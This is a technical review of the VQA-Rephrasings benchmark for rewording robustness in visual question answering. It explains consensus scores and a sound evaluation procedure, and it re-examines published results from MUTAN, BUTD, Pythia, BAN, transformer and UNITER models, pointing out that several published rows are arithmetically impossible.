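A model's CS(4) depends heavily on its CS(1), the share of single wordings it gets right. CS(4) can't be higher than CS(1), and the two are equal only if the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong.

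The score is lowest when the wrong answers are spread across as many groups as possible, because one wrong answer is enough to fail a group. Groups have 4(1 − *c*) wrong answers on average, so at most that share of groups can fail, and at least 4*c* − 3 must pass. When *c* is 0.75 or less, there are enough wrong answers to fail every group, and the minimum score is 0.

If a model has the same chance of error on every wording and its errors are independent, it answers all four correctly with probability *c*⁴, which lies between these limits.

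| CS(1) | Lowest possible CS(4) | CS(4) if errors were independent | Highest possible CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 13.0% | 60% |
| 70% | 0% | 24.0% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 41.0% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |

Kant and colleagues' baseline had an accuracy of 67.58%. If its errors were independent, its CS(4) would be 20.9% instead of 52.36%, and it would have no right answer in 1.1% of groups instead of 20.16%.

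Some of the difference comes from questions varying in difficulty, not from good handling of language. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording of an easy question and a 30% chance on each wording of a hard one, with equal numbers of both. CS(1) is then 60%, and even if the model's errors within each group are independent, CS(4) is (0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴) / 2, or 33.2%, instead of 0.6⁴, or 13.0%. A model therefore has to score well above the independent value before anyone can call it robust to rewording.

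Shah and colleagues write that a model with a higher average consensus score at high values of *k* is more robust to changes in language. That holds for two models with the same CS(1), but it can fail otherwise. Suppose model A gets all four wordings right in 60% of groups and three right in the other 40%, while model B gets all four right in half of the groups and none right in the rest. Model A has the higher CS(4), 60% against 50%, and is clearly more useful. But rewording a question can change whether A answers correctly in 40% of the groups, and it never does so for B.

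Dividing CS(4) by CS(1) is a simple way to adjust for accuracy. It gives the share of a model's right answers that come from groups it got entirely right. This share is 67% for model A, 100% for model B and 77.5% for the baseline of Kant and colleagues.

### Running the test

A sound run on VQA-Rephrasings goes as follows.

1. **Train on the VQA v2 training split only.** The rule covers the list of candidate answers too. The multimodal library counts answers in the training and validation splits together when it builds its list, which gives the model a little information about the test.
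2. **Choose settings without using the test questions.** Kant and colleagues tuned their models on machine-made rewordings of validation questions outside VQA-Rephrasings. There are 173,850 such questions. But the collection includes a question about every validation photograph, so all of them share a picture with a test group. Setting aside some of the training photographs avoids this.
3. **Predict answers to all 162,016 questions** with the same trained model and the same settings. If the model picks its words partly at random, switch that off, or run the same wording twice to see how often the answer changes by itself.
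4. **Mark every answer** against the ten human answers to the original question, which the *rephrasing_of* field identifies. Process the model's answers in the same way as the human ones. The multimodal library processes only the human answers, so a model that writes "Two" would get no credit where annotators said "two" and the library has stored "2".
5. **Count the right answers in each group** and look up its four scores in the first table of this section. Average each column over the 40,504 groups to get CS(1) to CS(4).
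6. **Compute ORI and REP**, the ordinary VQA accuracy on the 40,504 originals and on the 121,512 rewordings. These keep the partial credit that the consensus score throws away.
7. **Compute at least one flip rate**, and state which pairs it compares and which changes it counts.

VQA-CP rearranges the questions of VQA v2 so that the common answers in training differ from those in testing. Its training set could therefore include some of the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) dealt with this by dividing VQA-Rephrasings in the same way as VQA-CP before computing the consensus score.

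Three checks can reveal inconsistencies in the results before publication. As k rises from 1 to 4, each drop in CS(k) must be no larger than the one before. CS(1) must be at least (ORI + 3 × REP) / 4, the average accuracy over all four wordings, because the consensus score counts every partly credited answer as fully right. The any-change flip rate over all pairs must be at least 2(CS(1) − CS(2)).

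ORI should also be close to the model's accuracy on the whole validation split, since the originals are a random sample of it. With 40,504 questions, chance alone should rarely separate the two scores by more than about half a point, though taking one question per photograph gives slightly more weight to photographs with few questions. A gap of several points suggests a fault in the run, such as a different version of the model or answers matched to the wrong questions.

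## Reading the results of the 2018 models

Shah and colleagues used public code with default settings to run four existing models on VQA-Rephrasings: MUTAN, Bottom-Up Top-Down (BUTD), Pythia and Bilinear Attention Networks (BAN). All four were less accurate on the rewordings than on the original questions, and their consensus scores fell steeply as *k* rose. However, several published consensus scores are impossible under the published formula.

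### The four models

MUTAN is the only one of the four that encodes the question as a whole sentence. It does this with skip-thought, a network that other researchers had trained on running text to turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. It encodes the picture with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, then multiplies each number for the question by each number for the picture and learns a weight for each product. A full table of these weights would be enormous, so MUTAN builds it from a much smaller set.

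BUTD is the 2017 challenge winner that Teney and colleagues described. "Bottom-up" refers to its object detector, Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the picture likely to contain something, whatever the question is. "Top-down" refers to how the model uses the question to weight those regions.

Pythia, the model of Jiang and colleagues, extends BUTD with co-attention, which weights the words of the question as well as the regions of the picture. An ensemble of Pythia models (several copies that answer together) won the 2018 challenge with extra training data and image features from ResNet. Shah and colleagues describe Pythia as the winner when they discuss its results, but they tested it without the ResNet features, so its scores are not those of the winning entry. Their version also had no counting module and did poorly on questions that needed one.

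BAN weights each pair of a word in the question and a region of the image, instead of weighting words and regions separately. Its residual connections add the result of each round of weighting to what the model already had. At the time, its 69.64% accuracy on the VQA v2 test questions was the best of any single model trained without extra data. The other three scored 68.43% (Pythia), 66.25% (BUTD) and 63.20% (MUTAN).

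Shah and colleagues give two examples of Pythia's answers changing with the wording of a question. Pythia answered "banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza" to four wordings of a question about what was in a basket. It answered "yes" twice and "no" twice to four wordings of a question about whether it was safe to turn left. These examples are hand-picked, so they show only how much the answers can vary.

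### The published scores

The table gives all seven rows that Shah and colleagues published, in percentages. ORI is VQA accuracy on the original questions, and REP is VQA accuracy on the rewordings.

| Model | ORI | REP | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 |
| BUTD + CC | 62.44 | 52.58 | 61.66 | 50.79 | 44.68 | 42.55 |
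| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 |
| Pythia + CC | 64.52 | 55.65 | 64.36 | 55.45 | 50.92 | 44.30 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 |
| BAN + CC | 65.87 | 56.59 | 65.77 | 56.94 | 51.76 | 48.18 |

"CC" stands for cycle-consistent training, the paper's proposed remedy. In these figures, it raised CS(4) by 8.08 points for BUTD, 4.81 for Pythia and 8.31 for BAN.

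Without the remedy, the losses are:

| Model | ORI to REP (points) | CS(1) to CS(4) (points) | Share of CS(1) lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 12.21 | 23.92 | 42% |
| BUTD | 10.29 | 26.08 | 43% |
| Pythia | 9.88 | 23.94 | 38% |
| BAN | 9.10 | 25.01 | 39% |

BAN's accuracy fell by about a seventh when the questions were reworded, and MUTAN's fell by about a fifth. The more accurate a model was on the original questions, the less its accuracy fell.

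MUTAN lost the most, which is a little surprising because its encoder takes in the whole sentence and might be expected to cope better with a new phrasing than one that works word by word. Shah and colleagues remarked that even MUTAN suffered. But MUTAN also processes the picture differently and was the weakest model to begin with, so its result provides little evidence about sentence encoders. Testing them would require changing only the question encoder in one model.

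Shah and colleagues also noted that the consensus score drops further as *k* grows. This happens with any model that gets some groups partly right, because the score can never rise with *k*, so only the size of the drop is informative. CS(1) minus CS(4) is the share of all answers that are right but belong to a group with at least one wrong answer. By the published figures, that is about a quarter of each model's answers.

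### Two scales in one comparison

In their preprint, Shah and colleagues wrote that Pythia's performance "is reduced to a consensus score of 39.49%" at *k* = 4. The gap of about 25 points between this score and Pythia's accuracy of 64.08% is not necessarily the drop caused by rewording.

The two figures differ in the rule for credit, the set of questions and the number of answers that have to be right. The 64.08% is the average VQA accuracy, which gives partial credit, on the original questions alone. The 39.49% is the share of groups in which each of the four answers matches at least one annotator's.

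The drop to 39.49% should be measured from Pythia's CS(1), 63.43%, not from its 64.08% accuracy on the original questions. These two figures are close only because two effects nearly cancel. Including the rewordings, on which Pythia's accuracy is 54.20%, lowers its average accuracy from 64.08% to 56.67%, which is (64.08 + 3 × 54.20) / 4. Counting every partly credited answer as fully right then raises it by 6.76 points, to 63.43%.

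If the lenient marking adds about as much on the original questions alone, Pythia matched at least one annotator on roughly 71% of them. A comparison of the originals with the full groups should therefore mark both by the lenient rule, and would probably show a fall of more than 30 points. The difference between ORI and REP shows the effect of rewording on ordinary accuracy, since both are averages of VQA accuracy.

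### Four impossible rows

A set of scores is impossible if the fall from CS(3) to CS(4) is larger than the fall from CS(2) to CS(3), because the share of groups with exactly two right answers then comes out negative. The published scores give:

| Model | Fall from CS(1) to CS(2) | Fall from CS(2) to CS(3) | Fall from CS(3) to CS(4) | Implied share of groups with two right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 13.05 | 4.69 | 6.18 | −8.9% |
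| BUTD | 13.59 | 6.42 | 6.07 | 2.1% |
| BUTD + CC | 10.87 | 6.11 | 2.13 | 23.9% |
| Pythia | 11.40 | 6.09 | 6.45 | −2.2% |
| Pythia + CC | 8.91 | 4.53 | 6.62 | −12.5% |
| BAN | 11.80 | 5.63 | 7.58 | −11.7% |
| BAN + CC | 8.83 | 5.18 | 3.58 | 9.6% |

MUTAN, Pythia, Pythia + CC and BAN all fail. Pythia has the smallest miss, 0.36 points, but rounding can account for only about 0.02 of that. These results come from arithmetic on the published figures, and Shah and colleagues do not discuss them.

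The four rows therefore can't come from applying the published formula to full groups of four, and every group in the collection is full. A stricter or looser definition of a right answer wouldn't explain them, and neither would partial credit. Even if a program multiplied the VQA accuracies of the answers in each subset, or took the lowest, the last drop couldn't be larger than the one before it.

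The BUTD row barely passes, and the shares it implies are odd. Three answers are right in 24.3% of groups and one in 27.3%, but two are right in only 2.1%. For comparison, Kant and colleagues' baseline had three right in 12.7% of groups, two in 8.0% and one in 6.8%.

A rough calculation shows how odd the 2.1% figure is. Suppose each question has its own chance *c* of getting a right answer, the same for every wording. The fall from CS(1) to CS(2) is then the average of *c*(1 − *c*) over all questions, and the share of groups with exactly two right answers is the average of 6*c*²(1 − *c*)². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so with a fall of 13.59 points, at least 6 × 0.1359², or 11%, of groups should have exactly two right answers. Real models don't follow this assumption exactly, so 2.1% is possible but hard to believe.

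The BUTD + CC row is odd in the opposite way. The model got two answers right in 23.9% of groups, three right in 8.5% and one right in 3.1%. Only the BAN + CC row looks ordinary.

### The rule in the caption

The table's caption describes CS(*k*) as a score that is non-zero only if the model answers at least *k* rewordings correctly. This is true of the formula too, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a group scores 1 if at least *k* answers are right and 0 otherwise. *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (Le, 2021), a doctoral thesis that uses the same test, describes the score in nearly those terms.

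The published figures don't fit this rule either. Under it, CS(1) would be the share of groups with at least one right answer. This would include every group whose original question earned any credit, so CS(1) could not be lower than ORI. But CS(1) is lower in all seven rows, by 2.40 points for MUTAN and 0.09 for BAN.

The caption's rule fails a second test more clearly. Under that rule, a group with three right answers would count towards CS(1), CS(2) and CS(3), and a group with one right answer towards CS(1) only. The average of the four scores would therefore be the share of all answers that are right. That share must be at least as high as the average accuracy over the four wordings, because it counts partly credited answers as fully right.

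| Model | Share of answers right under the caption's rule | Average accuracy over the four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 43.0% | 49.9% |
| BUTD | 45.6% | 53.8% |
| Pythia | 50.2% | 56.7% |
| BAN | 51.3% | 58.1% |

The three rows with cycle-consistent training fail this test in the same way, by 3 to 5 points. The published formula at least passes it, since CS(1) is 6.5 to 6.9 points above the average accuracy in every row.

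### Looking for an explanation

Typing errors are an unlikely cause, since there would have to be at least one in each of four rows. The program may instead have used different groups for different columns. Shah and colleagues describe a group as *n* rephrasings, so perhaps they scored *k* = 1 to 3 on the three rewordings alone and included the original question only for *k* = 4.

All seven rows are possible under that reading. But it would mean that BAN got the original question wrong 16% of the time when it answered all three rewordings correctly (1 − 39.87/47.45), and got the third rewording wrong only 11% of the time when it answered the other two correctly. The other three models without the remedy have the same pattern. Since all four models were better at the original questions than at the rewordings, this reading seems unlikely.

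There is some evidence that the figures come from more than one version of each model. ORI should be within about half a point of a model's accuracy on the whole validation split, and Shah and colleagues published both:

| Model | Whole validation split | ORI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 61.04% | 59.08% | 1.96 |
| BUTD | 65.05% | 61.51% | 3.54 |
| Pythia | 65.78% | 64.08% | 1.70 |
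| BAN | 66.04% | 64.97% | 1.07 |

All four differences are larger than half a point. BAN's figure for the whole split looks right, because *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports 66.1% for the same model on the same questions. The sampled questions may be slightly harder than average, since Le's models also scored a little lower on them, by 0.8 points in two cases. That could explain most of BAN's difference but not BUTD's.

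If Shah and colleagues took the two sets of accuracies from different training runs, they may have done the same with the consensus scores. Mixing runs that differ by a point or two would be enough to produce the impossible rows. This is a guess, and neither the paper nor its supplement mentions mixing runs.

The paper's text and table also disagree about Pythia. The text gives Pythia's gain in CS(4) from cycle-consistent training as 8.08 points, but in the table that is BUTD's gain and Pythia's is 4.81. Shah and colleagues may have named the wrong model. If the text is right, Pythia + CC scored 47.57% instead of 44.30%, and its row would pass the test, with falls of 8.91, 4.53 and 3.35 points. The row for Pythia without cycle-consistent training would still fail.

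The code that produced the scores would probably settle the matter. Shah and colleagues say on their project page that it is in a repository called VQA-Eval. Someone with the code could check whether it puts the original question in the group for every *k*, and whether it divides by the number of subsets of four questions or of three. They could also run it on an invented group with three right answers to see whether it returns 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

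### A later run of BUTD

The consensus scores are unsafe to quote, but the drop in accuracy on rewordings is much more reliable. Accuracy on the rewordings (REP) is below accuracy on the original questions (ORI) in all seven rows, by 8.9 to 12.2 points. Both are ordinary VQA accuracies, so the problem with the subsets doesn't affect them, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Some of the gap may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

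Le retrained BUTD, calling it UpDn, and tested it on the same collection along with two other models, MACNet and LOGNet. MACNet answers a question in several steps, choosing words and image regions again at each step. LOGNet, Le's own design, also works in steps and builds a graph of how the objects in the image are related.

| Model | Source | ORI | REP | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | Shah and colleagues | 61.51% | 51.22% | 10.3 |
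| BUTD | Le | 62.4% | 54.7% | 7.7 |
| MACNet | Le | 63.5% | 56.0% | 7.5 |
| LOGNet | Le | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |

All three of Le's models did worse on the rewordings, so the drop doesn't depend on one team's code, although its size does. Le's BUTD scored about 0.9 points higher than the earlier BUTD on the original questions and 3.5 points higher on the rewordings, so its drop was a quarter smaller.

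The reason for the difference isn't clear. Le used 100 regions per picture from a newer version of the object detector, and a recurrent network that reads the question in both directions. The better image regions probably don't explain the difference, since they should help with the originals about as much as with the rewordings. Reading in both directions might, because a rewording often moves the important words to another part of the sentence, but Le didn't test this separately.

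Le gives no consensus scores for this plain BUTD, only a copy of the earlier row. But Le does give scores for a modified version that was barely more accurate, with an ORI of 62.7% and a REP of 55.1%. Its CS(1) to CS(4) are 63.8%, 55.3%, 50.1% and 46.6%. The scores fall by 8.5, 5.2 and 3.5 points, so the row passes the test, as do the other three that Le added to the table. The modified version's CS(4) is 27% lower than its CS(1), compared with 43% lower for BUTD in the earlier paper. The plain model's CS(4) was therefore probably in the mid-forties, well above the published 34.47%.

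Using the 2019 table as a baseline can exaggerate a new method's gains. Le's remedy, GAP, trains a model to look at the regions that a separate program has matched to phrases in the question. BUTD with GAP had a REP of 55.7%, 4.5 points above the BUTD of Shah and colleagues, and its drop from ORI was 7.1 points instead of 10.3. Compared with Le's own BUTD, the gain in REP is 1.0 point and the drop shrinks from 7.7 to 7.1. Le's retraining of the plain model therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement in REP.

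## Reading the results of the 2019 and 2020 transformer models

The 2018 models learned to read questions mostly from the VQA v2 training split, which gives each question in a single wording. They were replaced by transformers, networks in which every word of the question and every region of the picture can draw directly on all the others. Instead of training the language part from scratch, developers started from an encoder already trained on large amounts of general text, usually BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some then pretrained the whole model on pictures paired with text before training it on VQA questions. These models scored much higher on VQA-Rephrasings, but rewording still lowered their accuracy by roughly five to eight points.

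### A transformer trained on paraphrases

Kant and colleagues' model has six transformer layers, encodes the question with a three-layer BERT and selects from the usual 3,129 answers. Only the object detector and the language encoder were pretrained. Kant and colleagues trained the model with and without machine-made paraphrases of the training questions. Some paraphrases came from a question generator and others from back-translation, in which a program translates a question into another language and back.

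| Extra training questions | Contrastive loss | CS(3) | CS(4) | VQA accuracy, whole validation split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 55.10 | 51.82 | 66.46 |
| Question generator | No | 54.92 | 51.85 | 64.50 |
| Question generator | Yes | 55.33 | 52.31 | 64.74 |
| Back-translation | No | 55.53 | 52.36 | 66.31 |
| Back-translation | Yes | 57.08 | 53.99 | 66.98 |

Adding paraphrases alone did very little. Ordinary training treats each question separately, so the model never learns which questions are paraphrases of each other. The contrastive loss is an extra training signal that provides that information.

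To compute this loss, the model first turns each question and its picture into a list of numbers. It then takes one question as a reference and compares its list with those of the other examples in the batch:

loss = −Σ α(*p*) log[ exp(*s*(*p*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*k*)/τ) ] / Σ α(*p*)

Here *s* is the similarity between the reference and another example, *p* runs over the examples with the same answer as the reference, *k* runs over the other examples in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the reference is close to the examples that share its answer and far from the rest. The weight α is 20 if *p* is a paraphrase of the reference and 1 if it only has the same answer. Without this weight, a question's one paraphrase in the batch would count no more than an unrelated question with the same answer, such as "yes". Removing the weight lowered CS(4) from 53.99% to 53.36%.

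The batches also include different questions about the same picture, and similar questions about other pictures, whose answers differ from the reference's. These discourage the model from ignoring either the question or the picture. Replacing them with random examples lowered CS(4) by 0.57 points.

The timing of the contrastive training mattered more than either of these choices. The best version alternated three ordinary training steps with one contrastive step. When Kant and colleagues did all the contrastive training before the ordinary training, CS(4) fell to 49.20%, lower than with no contrastive loss.

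The contrastive loss produced a small but real improvement, if a second training run would give similar figures. The share of groups in which the model's success depended on the wording fell from 27.5% to 26.3%, and the rate at which a right answer became wrong on another wording fell from 11.2% to 10.5%. Kant and colleagues reported one score per version and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point in their table mean little.

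Their comparison with earlier models is less reliable. They copied the scores for Pythia and BAN, with and without cycle-consistent training, from the 2019 paper instead of rerunning those models. Their plain transformer beats the copied BAN score by 12 points in CS(4), although it is only 0.4 points more accurate on the whole validation split. But the BAN row is one of the four rows that the published formula can't have produced. Le later trained a slightly modified BUTD that scored 46.6% in CS(4), about 5 points below the transformer.

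### Models pretrained on pictures and text

Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, tested models pretrained on picture-text pairs. UNITER is a single transformer that processes the words and image regions together, with 12 layers in the base version and 24 in the large one. VILLA is UNITER with adversarial training, in which a program looks for the small changes to the numbers representing the words and regions that are most likely to make the model fail, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway. The text and the picture themselves stay the same.

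Li and colleagues also proposed their own method, MANGO, which trains a small second network to produce damaging changes instead of searching for one each time. It randomly blanks out some image regions and inserts placeholder words into the question.

| Model | VQA accuracy | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER base | 64.56 | 71.29 | 63.95 | 59.48 | 56.31 |
| VILLA base | 65.35 | 72.18 | 65.28 | 60.99 | 57.93 |
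| UNITER base + MANGO | 65.80 | 72.66 | 66.03 | 61.92 | 58.95 |
| UNITER large | 67.64 | 74.44 | 67.93 | 63.85 | 60.86 |
| VILLA large | 68.16 | 74.93 | 68.65 | 64.61 | 61.61 |
| UNITER large + MANGO | 68.33 | 75.20 | 69.21 | 65.38 | 62.58 |

All six rows pass the test for impossible scores, as do the eleven full rows that Kant and colleagues printed.

### What the accuracy column measures

Li and colleagues compare their accuracies with the 56.59% that BAN scored with cycle-consistent training, and report an improvement of 11.74 points. But 56.59% is BAN's accuracy on the rewordings alone (REP), and their accuracies almost certainly include the original questions, which are easier.

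They put the test at 162,000 questions, which matches 40,504 groups of four (162,016) rather than the 121,512 rewordings alone, so the accuracy column in the table above probably covers all four wordings. The gap between CS(1) and accuracy also suggests this. In the 2019 results, CS(1) was 6.5 to 6.9 points above the average accuracy over all four wordings, and in the table above it is 6.7 to 6.9 points above the accuracy column. If that column covered only the rewordings, on which models are less accurate, the gap should be about two points wider.

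With cycle-consistent training, BAN's average over all four wordings is (65.87 + 3 × 56.59) / 4 = 58.91%. Measured against this average, the improvement is 9.42 points instead of 11.74. That is nearly the same as the 9.43-point difference in CS(1), which covers all four wordings in both papers.

Li and colleagues don't report originals and rewordings separately, but a rough estimate is possible. On the whole validation split, UNITER base scored 70.34% and UNITER large 72.60%. If they did about as well on the originals, which are a random sample of that split, their accuracy on the rewordings would be:

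- UNITER base: (4 × 64.56 − 70.34) / 3 = 62.6%, a drop of 7.7 points;
- UNITER large: (4 × 67.64 − 72.60) / 3 = 66.0%, a drop of 6.6 points.

The sampled originals may be slightly harder than average. If each model scored 0.8 points lower on them, as two of Le's models did, both drops would shrink by about one point. Even so, UNITER base would lose nearly as much accuracy as the much older BUTD, which lost 7.7 points when Le retrained it, though UNITER base is more accurate on both original and reworded questions.

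### Better answers or steadier ones

Readers can use the four consensus scores to work out whether a model has a higher CS(4) because it answers more questions correctly or because it is less sensitive to wording.

| Model | All four right | Some right | None right | Right answer wrong on another wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD, modified (Le) | 46.6% | 30.6% | 22.8% | 13.3% |
| Transformer, back-translation (Kant and colleagues) | 52.4% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 11.2% |
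| Same, with contrastive loss | 54.0% | 26.3% | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| UNITER base (Li and colleagues) | 56.3% | 26.8% | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| UNITER base + MANGO | 59.0% | 24.2% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| UNITER large | 60.9% | 23.9% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| UNITER large + MANGO | 62.6% | 21.9% | 15.5% | 8.0% |

UNITER base's CS(4) is about 4 points higher than that of the transformer trained on back-translated questions. Most of the difference comes from groups in which the other model got nothing right, and the share of groups with mixed results is almost the same. So UNITER base is mainly better at answering the questions, and only a little more consistent across rewordings. Because the two models differ in more than their pretraining, this comparison doesn't show the effect of pretraining on pictures and text alone.

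MANGO, by contrast, left the share of groups with no right answer almost unchanged and moved about 2 to 2.5 percentage points of groups from mixed to fully right, which is what a remedy for sensitivity to rewording should do.

The method probably helps mostly by making the model's answers steadier in general, and it is less clear that MANGO improves the model's handling of language. When Li and colleagues applied MANGO's noise to the words alone, UNITER base's score rose from 64.56% to 65.63%. Applying it to the image regions alone raised the score almost as much, to 65.51%, though noise in the image can't teach a model that two phrasings mean the same thing. Steadier answers would also explain why MANGO raised accuracy on the ordinary validation questions, from 70.34% to 71.17%.

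### Which kind of pretraining helps

In *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, Jolly and Kapoor (2020) changed one part of a model at a time, whereas the comparisons so far were between different teams' models. They replaced BUTD's recurrent question encoder with SBERT, a version of BERT trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They also trained LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, from three starting points: random weights, BERT's weights in the language part only, and the published weights of a fully pretrained LXMERT.

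| Model | ORI | REP | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 63.13 | 54.27 | 8.9 |
| BUTD with SBERT | 62.50 | 57.21 | 5.3 |
| LXMERT, random start | 63.86 | 54.79 | 9.1 |
| LXMERT, language part from BERT | 64.86 | 58.21 | 6.7 |
| LXMERT, fully pretrained | 73.61 | 66.27 | 7.3 |

Randomly initialized LXMERT lost as much accuracy on the rewordings as BUTD did, so the transformer design alone made no difference. Starting the language part from BERT raised LXMERT's accuracy by 3.4 points on the rewordings and only 1.0 on the originals, which shrank the drop. With SBERT, BUTD gained even more on the rewordings relative to the originals, on which its accuracy fell slightly. The LXMERT comparison is the best evidence from the period that pretraining on text helps with rewording in particular, because the two models differ only in their starting values.

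Jolly and Kapoor give most of their gains as relative percentages. Their 20.95% gain for the fully pretrained LXMERT over the randomly initialized one is equal to 11.5 points on the rewordings.

The loss also depends on the type of answer. BUTD lost 5.5 points on yes-or-no questions, 8.5 on questions answered with a number and 11.5 on the rest. The smaller loss on yes-or-no questions makes sense, because a model that misreads one still has a good chance of guessing right. SBERT lost only 6.5 points on the rest and 4.3 on number questions, but it still lost 4.0 on yes-or-no questions.

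To explain the improvement, Jolly and Kapoor measured how similar each encoder's summary of a question was to its summaries of the three rewordings. The average similarity was 91% for SBERT and 60% for BUTD's recurrent network. They also reduced each question to its keywords, and SBERT's summary of the keywords was again closer to its summary of the full question (0.85 against 0.64). They concluded that SBERT retains the important words. This is plausible, but high similarity alone is weak evidence, because an encoder that gave nearly the same summary to every question would score even higher. Measuring the similarity between unrelated questions would show whether SBERT does this.

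The result for the fully pretrained LXMERT is less trustworthy. Jolly and Kapoor state that they used no VQA v2 validation questions in training or fine-tuning. But according to Li and colleagues, LXMERT's developers had already used the validation split in pretraining. The model may therefore have seen the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings with their answers, and each reworded question has the same picture and answer as its original.

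Li and colleagues dropped three other tests from their LXMERT experiments for this reason but kept VQA-Rephrasings. In their results, LXMERT is slightly less accurate than UNITER base on the VQA v2 test questions (72.31% against 72.70%) but 2.6 points more accurate on VQA-Rephrasings (67.20% against 64.56%), as one would expect from a model that had seen the questions before. UNITER's results are therefore safer evidence that pretraining on pictures and text helps.

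### Disagreements about the cause

Jolly and Kapoor argue that rewording hurts because the question encoder, trained only on VQA questions, summarises unfamiliar phrasings badly. Li and colleagues similarly attribute UNITER's advantage to the variety of text in its pretraining data, but they didn't test this.

Le thinks a more powerful encoder only partly solves the problem of rephrased questions. In Le's view, the root cause is that models treat a question as a string of words, and rephrasing changes the order of the words and which ones are next to each other. Le's method, GAP, therefore starts by parsing the question into a tree of phrases.

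In the published figures, the SBERT encoder cut BUTD's drop by 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 for GAP. But the two teams' plain BUTD models had different drops, 8.9 and 7.7 points, and nobody tested both remedies on the same model. Another measurement put plain BUTD's drop at 10.3 points, and the spread across the three values is larger than the effect of several of the proposed remedies.

Goel and colleagues disagree with the 2019 results on another point. They retested three of the 2018 models, measuring robustness as accuracy on rewordings of questions whose original versions the model had answered correctly. They then retrained each model with the added task of answering yes-or-no questions that follow from its own answers.

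| Model | Robustness before | Robustness after | Change in VQA accuracy, whole validation split (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 79.21% | 80.77% | −0.05 |
| BAN | 79.93% | 81.62% | −0.09 |
| Pythia | 79.31% | 82.40% | +0.90 |

In the 2019 table, the more accurate models lost less accuracy when questions were reworded. The three models here are within 0.7 points of one another in accuracy on the original questions. Much of that earlier ranking may therefore reflect how many original questions each model answered correctly.

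The extra training helped all three models, even though its questions were not rewordings. Pythia improved most, but it also became more accurate in general. The training also made the models' attention more consistent across rewordings. For Pythia, the average distance between the image regions it weighted for an original question and for its rewordings fell by more than a third.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the transformers' right-to-wrong rates, because the robustness measure starts from the original wording and may deduct points for partial credit. A robustness of about 80% seems to mean that a fifth of right answers turned wrong, twice the rate for UNITER base, but part of that difference comes from the measure.

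### Current models

The 2025 and 2026 papers found for this report use their own rewordings and give no scores for current models on VQA-Rephrasings. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes such robustness measures as not yet standardised. When a language model reworded the questions in *OpenView* (2025), the overall accuracy of GPT-5, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B changed little. But individual answers can change even when overall accuracy stays about the same. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about pathology slides changed 8–23% of their answers after rewording, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

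## Choosing between human-written and machine-made rewordings

People wrote and checked all 121,512 rewordings in VQA-Rephrasings. Programs can produce rewordings with little or no paid labour, by translating a question into another language and back, generating a new question from the picture and the answer, or replacing words according to rules. But many of these rewordings are faulty or nearly identical to the originals. Some researchers kept only rewordings that made a model fail, which inflates flip rates.

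### Back-translation

Kant and colleagues reworded their training questions with 88 pairs of translation models, which gave about 27 different rewordings per question. They used SBERT to score each rewording's similarity to the original and kept only those that scored at least 0.95 out of 1. The average score before this cutoff was 0.88, so it probably removed most rewordings. They then picked three of the remaining rewordings at random, which left an average of 2.89 per question after they removed duplicates.

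Such a high cutoff favours near-copies, and it still lets some errors through:

| Original | Rewordings that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| What is the elephant doing? | What's the elephant doing? / What's an elephant doing? / What's that elephant doing? |
| What is in the oven? | What was in the oven? / What is the meaning of the oven? |
| How many birds? | How many birds are? / How many birds are there? / How much birds? |

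A few bad rewordings, like the one about the meaning of the oven, do little harm in training data but would distort a test. Kant and colleagues did not measure how many of their rewordings were faulty. They gained almost nothing from simply adding them to the training data, whereas *A Picture May Be Worth a Hundred Words for Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports gains of 2.83 points for BAN and 3.07 for LXMERT from back-translated questions.

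Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, also tested a model on back-translated questions. Their program went through French and Portuguese, used several translations in each, and averaged the results. It scored each rewording *q′* of a question *q* by

*S*(*q*, *q′*) = min(1, *P*(*q′* | *q*) / *P*(*q* | *q*))

*P*(*q′* | *q*) is the probability that the round trip turns *q* into *q′*. Dividing it by *P*(*q* | *q*), the probability that the original comes back unchanged, makes scores comparable between questions. The program heavily penalised rewordings that contained unknown words or had an edit distance of more than 4 from the original, and kept the highest-scoring one for each question.

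On these machine-made rewordings, BUTD's accuracy on the VQA v2 validation questions fell from 63.32% to 54.03%, and its answer changed for 36.72% of the questions. This flip rate counts any change of answer. The 9.3-point drop is within the 7.7 to 10.3 points that BUTD lost on human rewordings.

However, when four people compared 100 of the questions with their rewordings, they judged only 84% to be similar in meaning. Even if the model's answer changed on all of the other 16%, it would still have changed on sound rewordings for about 21% of all the questions. With a sample of 100, that estimate could be off by about 7 percentage points, but that would still leave many sound rewordings that changed the answer.

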